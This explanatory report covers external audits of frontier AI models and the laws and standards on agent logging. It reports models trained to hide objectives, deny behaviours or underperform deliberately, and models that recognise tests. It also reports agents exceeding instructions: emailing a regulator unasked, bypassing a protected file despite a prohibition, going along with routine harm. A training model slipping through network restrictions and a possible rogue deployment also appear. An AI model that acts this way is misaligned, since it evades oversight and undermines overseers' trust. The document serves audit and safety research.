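To find out whether managers ignored a correct warning, an auditor needs access to both the model and the minutes of the company's meetings. Some recent audits have therefore combined several kinds of access. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought, and to non-public information, such as how the companies used these models internally. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), METR concluded that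 agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge. METR could not have reached this conclusion just by querying public models, because it also depends on how closely the companies monitor their own agents.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final version of a model is too late. The Hugging Face attack, for example, arose much earlier in development. Apollo wants outside evaluators to have the same access as employees. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had begun receiving such access. thezvi welcomed OpenAI's agreements with four outside groups in November, but thinks they fall short of the employee-level access that the company's chief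 executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

### What querying alone can miss

Suppose the writing agent has a fault that appears once in 10,000 runs. An auditor who runs 1,000 tests has about a 10% chance of seeing it:

$$1 - (1 - 0.0001)^{1000} \approx 0.095$$

For a 95% chance, the auditor needs about 30,000 tests:

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1 - 0.0001)} \approx 29{,}956$$

A fault that occurs in about 1 of every 10,000 runs would happen about once a day at a company with 10,000 runs a day. If an auditor runs 1,000 tests and sees no failure, they can say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. At this company, that could still mean up to 30 failures a day.

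Somebody also has to recognise the failure. If the program that grades the tests misses half of all failures, the auditor needs about 60,000 tests.

The arithmetic assumes that the tests resemble real use. A model might flatter only users who say they work for a particular company. A million tests in which nobody mentions that company would not reveal the flattery.

Auditors can improve their chances of finding a fault by searching for it instead of sampling at random. If they guess what provokes the fault and write tests in which it appears once in 100 runs on average, 300 runs are enough for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Some interfaces also return the probability of each token, so auditors can calculate how likely the model is to write a particular sentence without waiting for it to appear, though they have to know which sentence to look for.

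### Experiments with planted faults

Researchers test how well auditors search by planting a fault in a model and asking people who don't know what the fault is to find it. In the best-known experiment of this kind, published in March 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit errors in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training, and to hide that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model.

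Three teams had the weights and the training data, and all three found the hidden objective. Their methods included probing the model's behaviour, searching the training data, and using sparse autoencoders, which break down activations into features a person can interpret. The fourth team could only query the model and did not find the objective. This suggests that access matters, but one team's failure is weak evidence, since that team may have been less skilled or less lucky. The result also can't show whether the weights or the training data helped the other teams more.

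*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) cites a second experiment, in which Taylor and colleagues (2025) looked for models that deliberately underperformed on tests. Queries alone were not enough to identify them. Retraining worked better, because a single correct example restored the models' full performance. However, retraining sometimes improved honest models too, so improvement did not prove deception.

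#### AuditBench

People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI agent as the investigator and built many models for it to examine.

1. They trained copies of an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, to show one of 14 behaviours, such as inventing citations or subtly favouring Russia's interests.
2. They taught each behaviour either through example conversations or through documents that described it.
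3. They then trained the models not to admit the behaviour, using a milder or a stricter method. This gave 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.
4. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned a model, usually with one extra tool, and then named ten behaviours it might have.
5. Another model checked whether any of the ten was right. The researchers repeated this 16 times for each model and tool.

| What the investigator had | Success rate |
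| --- | --- |
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, and plain text for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, and messages the model wrote in the user's place | 53.2% |
| Chat, and answers whose first words the investigator's side supplied | 51.6% |
| Chat, and a tool that altered activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

In the three most successful set-ups, a second model wrote varied prompts for the tool. When the investigator had to write its own prompts, these tools were no better than ordinary chat. The investigator left the text-continuation tool unused in two thirds of the runs.

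Tools that examine the model's internals gave mixed results. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and had the milder training, but lowered it by three to four percentage points on models with the stricter training. In one case, the investigator noticed a model's bias against AI regulation in one of 16 runs with ordinary chat, in eight with a sparse autoencoder, and in 15 with two of the tools that only query the model.

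Auditors may still need the weights. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the investigator, a small, cheap model, often failed to use good evidence, whereas the human teams in the 2025 experiment interpreted such evidence successfully. The best query tools also require control over the raw text that enters the model, which many commercial services don't offer. A developer could make audits more effective by allowing this control, without handing over the weights.

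The scoring was also generous, because the investigator had ten guesses. It always had to name ten behaviours, so its success rate doesn't show how often it would accuse a sound model. Even so, it averaged only 22.2% success on the hardest group of models, which had learned from conversations and had the stricter training. On those models, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

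#### Planted and natural faults

Planted faults are easier to find in some respects. Narrow training changes a small and readable part of a model's internals, as Sheshadri and colleagues note, while a fault that develops over months of ordinary training may be more diffuse. The investigator also knows there is a fault to find, whereas an auditor of a commercial model doesn't and has to decide when to stop looking.

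In other respects, natural faults may be easier to find. AuditBench's models were trained to deny their behaviour, and a model with a natural fault may not have been. Auditors of commercial models can also use complaints from users to decide where to look, and can compare the model with earlier versions.

The success rates therefore can't be applied directly to a real audit, but they show how little a clean result may prove. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model has a serious fault, and the auditor never reports one that isn't there. A clean result then lowers the chance to about 30% if the auditor finds 58% of faults, but only to about 44% if the auditor finds 22%.

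### Models that recognise a test

Testing a model is informative only if the model behaves in the test as it does in real use. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, may make the model behave better than it would in real use, or worse if it concludes that its actions have no real consequences.

In 2025, Needham and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of how well models can tell tests from real use. They collected 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asked nine leading models whether each came from a test or real use. They scored each model by the probability that it rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best model scored 0.83 overall, and scores reached 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work.

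*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 newer models on 746 transcripts, and they scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored highest among that company's models. These scores are not directly comparable with those from 2025, because the transcripts differed and Li and colleagues selected the most revealing questions for each model. Asking every model the same questions could understate a model's ability by up to 0.08. The models also tended to mistake conversations written by Claude models for real ones, and which model had written a conversation explained about 11% of the variation in the ratings.

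A model that can't recognise a test when asked is unlikely to recognise one unprompted, so Li and colleagues treat its score when asked as an upper limit on unprompted recognition. This assumes that the model answers honestly, which nobody has verified. Counting how often a model mentions a test unprompted gives a lower limit, because it may recognise a test without saying so. In one set of experiments in 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being in a test in up to a third of runs. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of such remarks rose from 20% to 80% during training.

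Evaluation awareness has already limited what an outside audit could conclude. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, reports that Apollo tested two early versions of the model in January 2026. Apollo found no egregious misalignment, but the model often remarked that it was being tested. Apollo therefore believed it could learn little about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. The system card also reports that Opus 4.6 made fewer such remarks than its predecessor. But according to the passage quoted in *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2 Frontier Alignment*, further analysis suggested that the model could often recognise tests without saying so.

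Anthropic also gave METR the unredacted version of its report on the risk that Opus 4.6 would sabotage people's work. In its review, METR (2026) disagreed mainly about how sensitive Anthropic's alignment tests were. It thought evaluation awareness might have weakened the test results, and pointed to some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's tests had missed.

A model that recognises a test does not necessarily behave differently. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) write that current models rarely appear to game evaluations. But Li and colleagues cite several studies in which altering the activations associated with evaluation awareness changed models' behaviour in safety tests. So an auditor can't assume that recognising a test has no effect, and the effect may be larger in some tests than in others.

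Li and colleagues recommend that auditors report, alongside their results, how recognisable their tests were. The UK's AI Security Institute already examines both. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether four models would sabotage safety research in a simulated AI company, and whether models could tell such simulations from real use.

#### More realistic tests

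Many audits now use Petri, an open-source program from Anthropic in which one model tests another. The auditing model invents a situation, plays the user and makes up the results of tool calls, and a judge scores the transcript. Petri is cheap to run and can try many situations, but the invented details can reveal to the model that it is being tested. In one study that Ahlqvist and colleagues cite, models rated 95% of Petri audits as less realistic than a real transcript.

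Ahlqvist and colleagues tried to make these audits more convincing. The auditing model drafted several versions of each step, and a copy of the tested model criticised them and picked the most realistic. To measure the effect, they showed a copy of the tested model one audit and one real transcript and asked which was more realistic. If audits were indistinguishable from real transcripts, it would choose the audit half the time.

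| Model tested | Ordinary audits judged more realistic | Revised audits judged more realistic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |

The revised audits were better on all four models but still far from indistinguishable. They also drifted from what the auditor wanted to test, particularly with GPT-5.5. When the researchers spent the same computing power on longer audits, they found more misbehaviour, but these audits were less realistic.

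Realism also changed what the audits found, and an auditor who used only blunt tests could have misjudged both GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. In ordinary audits, GPT-5.5 sometimes took drastic steps nobody had asked for, such as emailing a regulator, when it found blatant wrongdoing and could not reach a responsible person. The realistic audits did not create such situations, and GPT-5.5 raised its concerns with the people it was working with. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did worse in the realistic audits. It refused obviously harmful requests, but sometimes went along with harm that was part of routine work, even after noting the problem in its own reasoning.

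#### Evidence from deployment

Developers can also look for misbehaviour in real use, where there is no test for the model to recognise. Anthropic and OpenAI monitor their internal traffic and have found agents that exceeded their instructions. But outsiders generally can't see these data, and many open-weight models have no such monitoring. Monitoring also detects a fault only after it has occurred, and the data contain users' private information.

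Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, offer a compromise. They take a public record of a real session with a coding agent, cut it at a suitable point and have an auditing model continue from there, simulating the user and the tools. The auditing model only has to keep an existing project plausible for a few more steps, rather than invent a whole one.

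Lim and Neo compared these audits with a separate set of real sessions. A judging model chose the audits over the real sessions 42% of the time. It chose the original sessions that the audits came from 43% of the time, and audits that Petri generated from scratch 29% of the time. The tested model raised the possibility that something was artificial in five of 900 continuations, compared with one in 100 real sessions.

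This is encouraging, but the realism comparison used only ten sessions. The judge also came from the DeepSeek family, so two of the three tested models, Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Terra, might have noticed differences that it missed. Ahlqvist and colleagues asked the tested model itself, which is a stricter method. The absence of suspicious remarks isn't conclusive either, since a model can recognise a test without saying so.

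The audits found differences that would matter to a company choosing an agent. Lim and Neo gave the three models a task that required changing a protected file. When the instructions expressly prohibited bypassing the protection, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped doing so, but Kimi K3 sometimes still did. This fits a warning from Kimi's developer, Moonshot AI, that the model can be excessively proactive.

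#### Measuring awareness inside the model

An auditor with access to a model's activations can use them to check whether the model recognises a test, instead of asking it. Li and colleagues cite research that trained probes to detect evaluation awareness in Llama 3.3 70B, and a study in which this awareness increased predictably with model size across four families of open models. An auditor could apply a probe to every test and give less weight to tests where the probe indicates awareness.

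The auditor could also weaken the internal signal for awareness and run the test again. If the agent evades the filter in 2% of ordinary tests and in 20% with the signal weakened, the ordinary tests have probably understated the problem. But altering activations can have side effects, so the auditor should also alter them in unrelated ways, to check that the increase isn't simply due to damaging the model. The probe might also respond to something that tends to accompany tests, such as a tidy writing style, rather than to awareness.

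Measuring a model's activations can reveal a problem before release, which monitoring real use cannot, and it doesn't depend on tests that convincingly imitate real use. But developers of leading commercial models rarely give outsiders the access this requires. Ivanov guesses that Apollo lacked this access when it tested Opus 4.6.

### Trade secrets, theft and dangerous knowledge

Developers have reasons to limit access. Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. If an auditor's computer held a copy of the weights, a thief could steal the model from it. A version without safeguards might explain how to make a weapon. In fields such as biosecurity, even the test questions and answers can be dangerous to publish. *Frontier AI Auditing* adds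 that privacy law and export controls can restrict what auditors may see, and that an auditor who works for several developers might pass information between them.

Auditors also need to keep their tests secret, because a developer that sees the tests can train the model to pass them. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that companies promise not to view, keep or train on an auditor's tests without consent. It also suggests planting distinctive text in the tests, so that the auditor can later check whether a model has learned from them.

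These are good reasons not to give every auditor a copy of everything, but they don't rule out an audit. Auditors can work with secret material in several ways without taking it away.

#### Working on site

An auditor can work at the company's offices or on a monitored laptop that the company provides. Firms considering a merger similarly use "clean rooms", isolated places for examining confidential data. The company can also divide the material, so that one auditor sees the training records and another sees the biological tests.

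On-site work suits document review and interviews, which have no good automated substitute. But the auditor sees only what the company hands over and can't easily tell what is missing. Dividing the material among auditors protects secrets, but if one sees only training and another sees only deployment, both may miss a problem that involves the two.

Readers of the published findings know even less, because they can't see the evidence. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* partly addresses this by stating that, except where noted, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. Readers still have to trust METR on this, which is better than having to trust the developer.

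#### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave, or trusted execution environment, allows a test in which neither side sees the other's secrets.

1. The developer and the auditor agree on a program that runs the tests and releases only certain results.
2. The processor signs a statement of which program it has loaded, and both sides check it.
3. The developer sends the encrypted weights and the auditor sends the encrypted tests. Only the enclave can decrypt them.
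4. The enclave runs the tests, releases the agreed results and deletes the rest.

Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried such an arrangement with software from OpenMined, a non-profit, on NVIDIA's H100 processors. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, the trials have so far covered only small systems that were not in commercial use.

An enclave can prove which weights it loaded, but not that the live service runs the same ones for customers. The auditor would still have to compare the hashes of the two sets of weights. Both sides also have to trust the maker of the processor and the program they agreed on.

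#### Remote interfaces that return only results

With a remote interface, the model stays on the developer's computers. The auditor sends a test or a short program, the developer runs it, and the auditor receives only the result. The result can include measurements of the model's internal activity, such as a probe's score, without giving the auditor the activations themselves.

Limiting the output protects the weights very well. If each of 30,000 tests returns only "pass" or "fail", the auditor receives at most 30,000 bits, or less than four kilobytes, while the weights of a model with a trillion parameters take up about two terabytes at two bytes each. But four kilobytes can hold a page or two of text, so the limit would not protect a short secret such as a training method. To protect short secrets, the developer also has to review what each program calculates.

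This review may reveal the auditor's tests to the developer. Without an enclave, the auditor also can't be sure that the developer ran the test on the right model or returned the true result. An auditor with a trusted copy of the weights could check this, but the interface is meant to avoid the need for such copies.

A result alone also doesn't show whether the test worked. A "pass" could mean that the agent respected the filter, misunderstood the task or recognised the test. To tell which, the auditor needs to read at least some of the transcripts, perhaps on site, and to choose them at random so that the developer can't select flattering ones.

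None of these arrangements forces a company to disclose a model or document the auditor doesn't know about. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that developers still have considerable control over what outsiders see, which risks they examine and what the public learns. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests comparing records of computing power with the list of disclosed models, and protecting employees who report omissions. It also recommends that auditors draw an adverse inference if a company refuses access without an adequate reason, as financial auditors may when a client withholds evidence.

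## Standards and laws on what AI systems must record

Most of the records in the email example exist only if the company decides to keep them. Few laws require anyone to log an agent's actions, and most of the technical standards that would specify what to log are still drafts.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, requires logs only from "high-risk" systems. These include AI used for purposes listed in the Act (Verma and colleagues give hiring, school admissions and policing as examples) and safety-relevant AI in regulated products such as lifts and toys.

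Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The log must cover events that help people recognise when the system may present a risk or has changed substantially, and events that help the provider and the deployer monitor it. The provider is the company that puts the system on the market under its own name, and the deployer is the company that uses it.

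The provider must build in logging. Articles 19 and 26 require the provider and the deployer to keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law, such as the GDPR, provides otherwise. Breaches can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

None of these duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for products.

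Six months may be too short for a dispute. If an agent acts on 3 March and both companies delete their logs on 4 September, a customer who complains in October will find no record of the run. The provider must keep the system's technical documentation for ten years, so an auditor could still read what the system was able to log. Privacy is a better reason than storage to delete logs early. At the 512 bytes per event that Bindschaedler and colleagues measured, a company with 300,000 entries a day would need only about 28 gigabytes for six months and 560 gigabytes for ten years.

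Article 12 specifies what a log must contain for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification, such as software that searches for faces in a crowd. The log must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which inputs produced a match and who verified the result. An auditor could quickly check a log against that list. There is no similar list for agents, so the provider has to work out whether a blocked tool call or an approval is a relevant event.

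#### When a general-purpose agent falls outside the duties

The agent in the email example is not high-risk, because writing to customers is not one of the listed purposes. Article 12 therefore doesn't require the company to log the blocked draft, the approval or even the email.

The classification depends on the system's intended purpose, which the provider sets through its instructions, advertising and technical documentation. The Act also has rules for developers of general-purpose AI models. These developers must document the model and, for the most capable models, assess risks and report serious incidents. The rules don't require them to log what somebody else's agent did with the model in a particular run.

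The same agent can become high-risk if its use changes. Suppose a manager asks the writing agent to rank 200 job applications. The Act lists evaluating job applicants as a high-risk purpose. Under Article 25, a company that changes a general-purpose system's purpose to a high-risk one becomes its provider and must build in logging. The Act exempts narrow procedural tasks, which might cover an agent that only renamed the applicants' files, but the exemption never covers a system that profiles people.

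These rules suit software with one fixed use better than they suit agents, whose use can change with every request. If a company logs nothing because its agent is not high-risk, it has no record of the manager's request, so an auditor couldn't tell that the duty had ever applied. A company whose agent could plausibly take on such a task would do better to log every run.

### Technical standards

#### ISO/IEC 24970

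The international standards bodies ISO and IEC are writing a general standard for AI logs, ISO/IEC 24970. A draft (ISO/IEC, *Artificial intelligence*, 2025) went to a vote in November 2025. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, reported on 5 June that the text had reached the final-draft stage. The German standards body, DIN, already refers to "ISO/IEC 24970:2026" in its project entry, *Artificial intelligence* (2025), but still lists the German version as a final draft.

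The standard is voluntary, and a company that followed it would not automatically comply with the AI Act. Smith explains that ISO supplies the technical content while European standards connect it to the law. The European standard here is prEN 18229-1, a draft that went out for comment on 28 May 2026 and is not yet harmonised, according to the European standards committee's entry for it in CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). Once the EU cites a harmonised standard in its Official Journal, authorities presume that a company that follows it complies with the corresponding part of the law. *A look into draft standards for AI system logging*, from the German engineering association VDE, says the European draft covers how to use risk management to choose which events to log, which events deployers need for monitoring, and what the instructions for use should say about logs.

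The 2025 draft of ISO/IEC 24970 has the company choose what to log according to risk. The company decides which events to detect, which of them are relevant and which relevant ones to log, and it must explain and justify its criteria in the technical documentation. The documentation must also cover how long the company keeps logs and what the system does if the log fills up. What the system does then matters for agents, because an agent that keeps working with a full log leaves no record of its later actions.

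The draft's introduction acknowledges that developers can't fully know what is important to log until the system is running. This is a problem for agents. For example, a company that didn't foresee that its agent might reword a blocked email could log only sent emails and give a sensible justification. An auditor would learn from the documentation why the blocked email wasn't logged, but couldn't read it.

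Much of the draft would suit an agent. It allows for entries about decisions, human overrides and handovers between AI systems, and it requires links between related events where the links are necessary to manage risk, relevant to the system's purpose and technically feasible. However, the triggers it names are mostly for a system that answers requests: software errors, unusual inputs, possible attacks, user requests and their outcomes, bias, and drift in the model's performance. It also has a category for human oversight, but it names no trigger for a tool call, a retry or a delegation. The clause on traceability recommends timestamps but doesn't require them, although missing times hampered the investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

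#### IEEE 7001

In December 2021, IEEE, an international association of engineers, approved IEEE 7001, a voluntary standard on the transparency of autonomous systems. It covers both robots and software, and sets separate levels of transparency, from 0 to 5, for users, the public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses.

The separation is useful because these groups need different things. A button that explains the agent's last action may satisfy the employee who uses it, but an investigator needs recorded data about the run. A company could score well for users and 0 for investigators, so a claim to "meet IEEE 7001" means little unless it names the group and the level. The standard is older than today's tool-using agents, and a company would have to translate its general requirements into fields for tool calls, approvals and delegation.

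#### The IETF draft for agents

Bindschaedler and colleagues cite a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) that defines a hash-chained audit record format specifically for agents. They note that it lacks Merkle trees, selective disclosure and any evaluation. Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft, which is not binding and expires after six months unless renewed. A company that builds its log around one can expect the format to change or disappear.

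A common format would still be valuable, partly because any difference in how an event is written changes its hash. If one firm's software writes an event as "tool, time" and another's writes the same event as "time, tool", the hashes differ although nobody has altered the record. Bindschaedler and colleagues avoid this by using an encoding that fixes the order of fields and the way numbers are written.

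A format with named fields also makes records easier to search. In one set of tests, structured queries about safety checks and delegations returned only relevant events. With an ordinary text search, only 1.3% of the results for safety checks and 7.7% of those for delegations were relevant, so an auditor reading through them could easily miss the relevant events.

### Frameworks from Singapore, China and the United States

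Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. The framework is voluntary, but unlike the AI Act, it deals specifically with agents. It recommends that companies limit an agent's permissions, link each agent's identity to a responsible person or department, and require human approval for important or irreversible steps. For logging, it recommends first deciding what to monitor and prioritizing high-risk activities such as payments and database changes.

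Under this advice, the email agent's records would probably show who approved the email, but they might not include the five database queries, since reading data is less obviously risky than changing it. The framework sets no legal minimum period for keeping logs.

China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, issued version 2.0 of its *AI Safety Governance Framework* in September 2025. It calls on operators of large-model services to keep logs of system and user activity. Those logs could include an agent's tool calls, but an operator could read the provision as covering only logins, prompts and responses. The framework is guidance, whereas China's Cybersecurity Law is binding and requires network operators to keep network logs for at least six months. However, a network log may show only that the agent contacted a mail server. Verma and colleagues also describe China's 2023 rules on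 generative AI, which are binding and include record-keeping about AI and datasets. An auditor could use these records to investigate how a model was developed, but not to establish who approved an email an agent sent.

The security agency CNCERT goes further for one product, the open-source assistant OpenClaw, and recommends a complete mechanism for logging and auditing operations.

In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has no finished standard for agents' records. It asked the public for information on agent security in January 2026, and its cybersecurity centre published a concept paper on agent identity in February. The paper's open questions include how to make agents' logs tamper-proof and how to link an agent's action to the person who authorised it.

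NIST is also adapting SP 800-53, its general catalogue of security controls, to AI systems, including agents. The existing catalogue requires each log entry to establish what type of event occurred, when and where it occurred, its source, its outcome, and the identity of the people or programs involved. The organisation chooses which events to log and how long to keep the entries. Private companies can choose whether to apply the catalogue, but federal agencies must, so these fields are already the minimum for log entries about an agency's agent. They don't include the text of an email the agent sends, the rule that allowed it, or any link to an earlier attempt.

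### The Auditability Card

Nian and colleagues propose a much shorter document, the Auditability Card, in which developers would disclose what their agent systems record. It resembles a model card, the short summary developers publish of a model's uses and test results. Its first five questions match the auditor's five, and the sixth is about what happens when logs are missing or separated from the agent's output.

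The table shows the filled-in card for the email agent, assuming that the company sends tool calls through a gateway like Aegis and gives the last hash to its auditor every evening.

| Card question | The email agent |
| --- | --- |
| 1. Which policy-relevant actions does the system record? | Database queries, drafts and emails, with full arguments and results. Calls made from inside a script bypass the gateway. |
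| 2. Which phases of a run does it cover? | Proposed, blocked, awaiting approval, approved, executed and failed. The log does not link a retry to the blocked attempt. |
| 3. Which policies can a machine check? | Approval before external email, the disclaimer, permitted tables and attachments. It cannot check whether a text identifies a customer. |
| 4. What chain of responsibility is available? | The employee, the agent, the mail tool and the approver. If the agent delegates work to another agent, the chain breaks. |
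| 5. What protects the record? | Signatures and a hash chain, with the key in the company's hands. The company could still rewrite the entries since the last evening. |
| 6. What happens if logs are missing? | The mail gateway's log shows that the email left. No second record shows the approval. |

A customer choosing between two agents could learn a lot from these answers. The fourth and sixth, for example, are reasons to ask for a delegation record and a second copy of approvals before signing a contract. Nian and colleagues argue that a system's answers may be poor but should not be allowed to be ambiguous. In their example card for Aegis, they report that the program does not cover delegation chains and cannot recover missing logs.

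The card is voluntary and sets no retention period. Its answers also describe how a system should work, and nobody checks whether it does. Nian and colleagues propose that agent frameworks generate part of the card automatically from their settings. This would save work, but a setting can show only that approval logging is on, not that approvals reach the log. A company could make the card more convincing by adding measurements from scripted runs, such as "the log contained 9 of 10 actions and omitted the approval".

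The second answer is also difficult because, if a log contains no approval phase, either nobody approved the email or the software failed to record the approval. Nian and colleagues say that resolving this may require explicit markers at the start and end of each phase, but they do not solve the measurement problem. The card would be clearer if it included a question about how to tell whether a missing phase did not occur or was not recorded.

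### The disputed email under three instruments

The table applies Article 12 of the AI Act, the 2025 draft of ISO/IEC 24970 and NIST's existing catalogue to the disputed run, assuming the company does only what each instrument explicitly requires. For the AI Act, it also assumes the agent is high-risk, since otherwise Article 12 would leave all five questions unanswered. For NIST, it assumes a federal agency runs the agent.

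| Auditor's question | AI Act, Article 12 | ISO/IEC 24970 draft | NIST SP 800-53 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What happened? | Partly answered: risk-relevant events, but not necessarily the email's text | Partly answered: the request and its outcome, with as much content as the company judges relevant | Partly answered: that an email went out, when and from where, but not its text |
| In what context? | Unanswered, unless the provider treats blocks and retries as relevant | Partly answered: links between events where risk requires them | Partly answered: the order of logged events, but no link from the retry to the block |
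| Did it comply? | Unanswered: no approval field | Unanswered, unless the company logs approvals as human oversight | Unanswered, unless the agency chooses to log approvals |
| Who was responsible? | Unanswered: it requires names only for biometric identification | Partly answered: the source of an entry, but not necessarily the delegation chain | Partly answered: those involved in each event, but not the delegation chain |
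| Can the evidence be trusted? | Unanswered: no tamper evidence | Partly answered: the company sets its own integrity requirements | Partly answered: protection against unauthorised changes, but not against the agency itself |

The most important gap is in the third row. The company requires prior approval for external email, but none of the three instruments explicitly requires a record of approvals. A company could comply with any of them and its auditor could still have to return the verdict "undecidable".

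The company can close much of this gap by using the choices that the standards and laws leave to it. If its risk assessment under ISO/IEC 24970 lists "the agent sends an email without approval" as a risk, approvals become relevant events and the company has a clear reason to log them. If the assessment also lists "the agent evades the filter", the company has the same reason to log blocked drafts and the links between attempts. An auditor should therefore read the risk assessment alongside the log and check whether the assessment omits any of the company's own rules.

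### Are regulators converging?

The Singapore report on agents claims that regulators and standards bodies are converging on a baseline in which audit trails are automatic, tamper-evident and comprehensive enough to reconstruct an agent's chain of decisions. It cites the OECD's principles, TC260's framework, CNCERT's recommendations and Article 12.

The word "automatic" is well supported. Article 12 uses it, and an operator could hardly log a large service's activity by hand. Regulators in several countries agree that AI systems should leave records, though the OECD's principles and the Chinese documents in this list are not binding.

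The evidence for "tamper-evident" is much weaker, because none of the passages the report quotes from these four sources mentions tamper evidence. The report's examples of it come from companies, including IBM and Alibaba Cloud. NIST's catalogue includes cryptographic protection of logs, but its standard baselines require this only for systems where a failure could do severe harm. In February, NIST was still asking how to make agents' logs tamper-proof.

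CNCERT advises comprehensive logging for OpenClaw, but Article 12 and the ISO/IEC draft limit logging to relevant events, and the draft lets the company decide which events are relevant. There are good reasons to log selectively, such as privacy and cost, but an auditor can't assume that a selective log is enough to reconstruct a run.

The claim is more convincing about where expert advice is heading than about what the law requires. Even in the EU, where the logging duty will be strongest, if a company's general-purpose agent sends a customer's account number to a stranger in January 2028, the AI Act may not have required the company to log that run.

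## Standards and laws on audits and auditors

A company that keeps good records can still refuse to show them to outsiders, or hire an auditor who asks few questions. Readers of a published audit often can't tell how thorough the auditor was. Two auditors might both report finding no sign of a problem, one after three weeks of sending questions to a model and the other after a year inside the company.

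### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing*, by Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposes that every auditor state which of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) the audit reached. The level describes how much confidence the evidence supports, not how well the company did, so an audit could reach a high level and still conclude that the company's safeguards are bad.

| Level | Duration and estimated cost | Main access | What the auditor takes on trust |
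| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Queries to several versions of one system, an overview of its safeguards, a few key staff | Most of what the company states |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some access to models' internals, samples of training logs, records of computing power, staff in several departments | That the samples are representative and the company is not deceiving the auditor |
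| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models, training data and relevant internal messages, with continuous monitoring | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Also hardware inspections, unannounced visits and tamper-evident logs throughout | That nobody has found a new way around the checks or a flaw in well-studied cryptography |

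The cost estimates are very uncertain. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the developers closest to the state of the art. They concede that some other industries would not call an AAL-1 review an audit.

At higher levels the auditor examines more of the company, because a correct finding about one component may not hold for the whole. A company may control its flagship model well while running a research model with wider permissions elsewhere. It may change a filter a week after the test. Safe components can combine into an unsafe system, and a company can secure its public interface but leave its weights exposed to theft.

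### One claim at each level

Suppose a company claims that its agents cannot reach the open internet during training.

An AAL-1 auditor can test how well the model breaks out of a simulated network. But the interface for sending queries is not part of the training network, so the test provides no evidence about the real barriers. For those, the auditor has only a written statement from the company and perhaps a diagram, and could honestly report only that nothing they saw contradicted the company.

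For AAL-2, the auditor would read incident reports, interview the engineers who maintain the network filter and try to get out of the training environment. They would also check the network records of some past runs. If one training run in 1,000 makes an outside connection, a random sample of 200 runs has only an 18% chance of including such a run. The auditor also has to trust that the company has disclosed every cluster of computers it trains on.

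With AAL-3 access, the auditor would monitor the network traffic of every declared run for years. They would also add up the computing power those runs used and compare it with what the company owns, so a large undeclared run would show up as a discrepancy. If the company changed the filter, the finding would lapse until somebody tested the new one.

An AAL-4 auditor assumes that the company may be feeding false data to the monitors. Several teams with no equipment or software in common would check the company's claim separately. They would visit data centres unannounced, take hardware samples apart to look for tampering, and offer rewards to employees who report hidden computers.

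OpenAI's incident of 20 September 2026, in which a model in training got through a gap in the network restrictions, suggests how useful each audit level is. An AAL-1 auditor would almost certainly have missed the gap, and an AAL-2 auditor would have found it only by trying the same route. AAL-3 monitoring would probably have caught the connection as it happened, but by then any claim that the restrictions worked would already have been false. AAL-4 would have added little, because its extra checks are mostly aimed at deception and nobody has suggested that OpenAI was lying about its restrictions.

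No assurance level can prove that an agent cannot make an outside connection. An AAL-3 auditor could more safely confirm a narrower claim, such as "no agent has made an outside connection since March, and we would have seen one within a minute".

#### Why the two highest levels are not yet feasible

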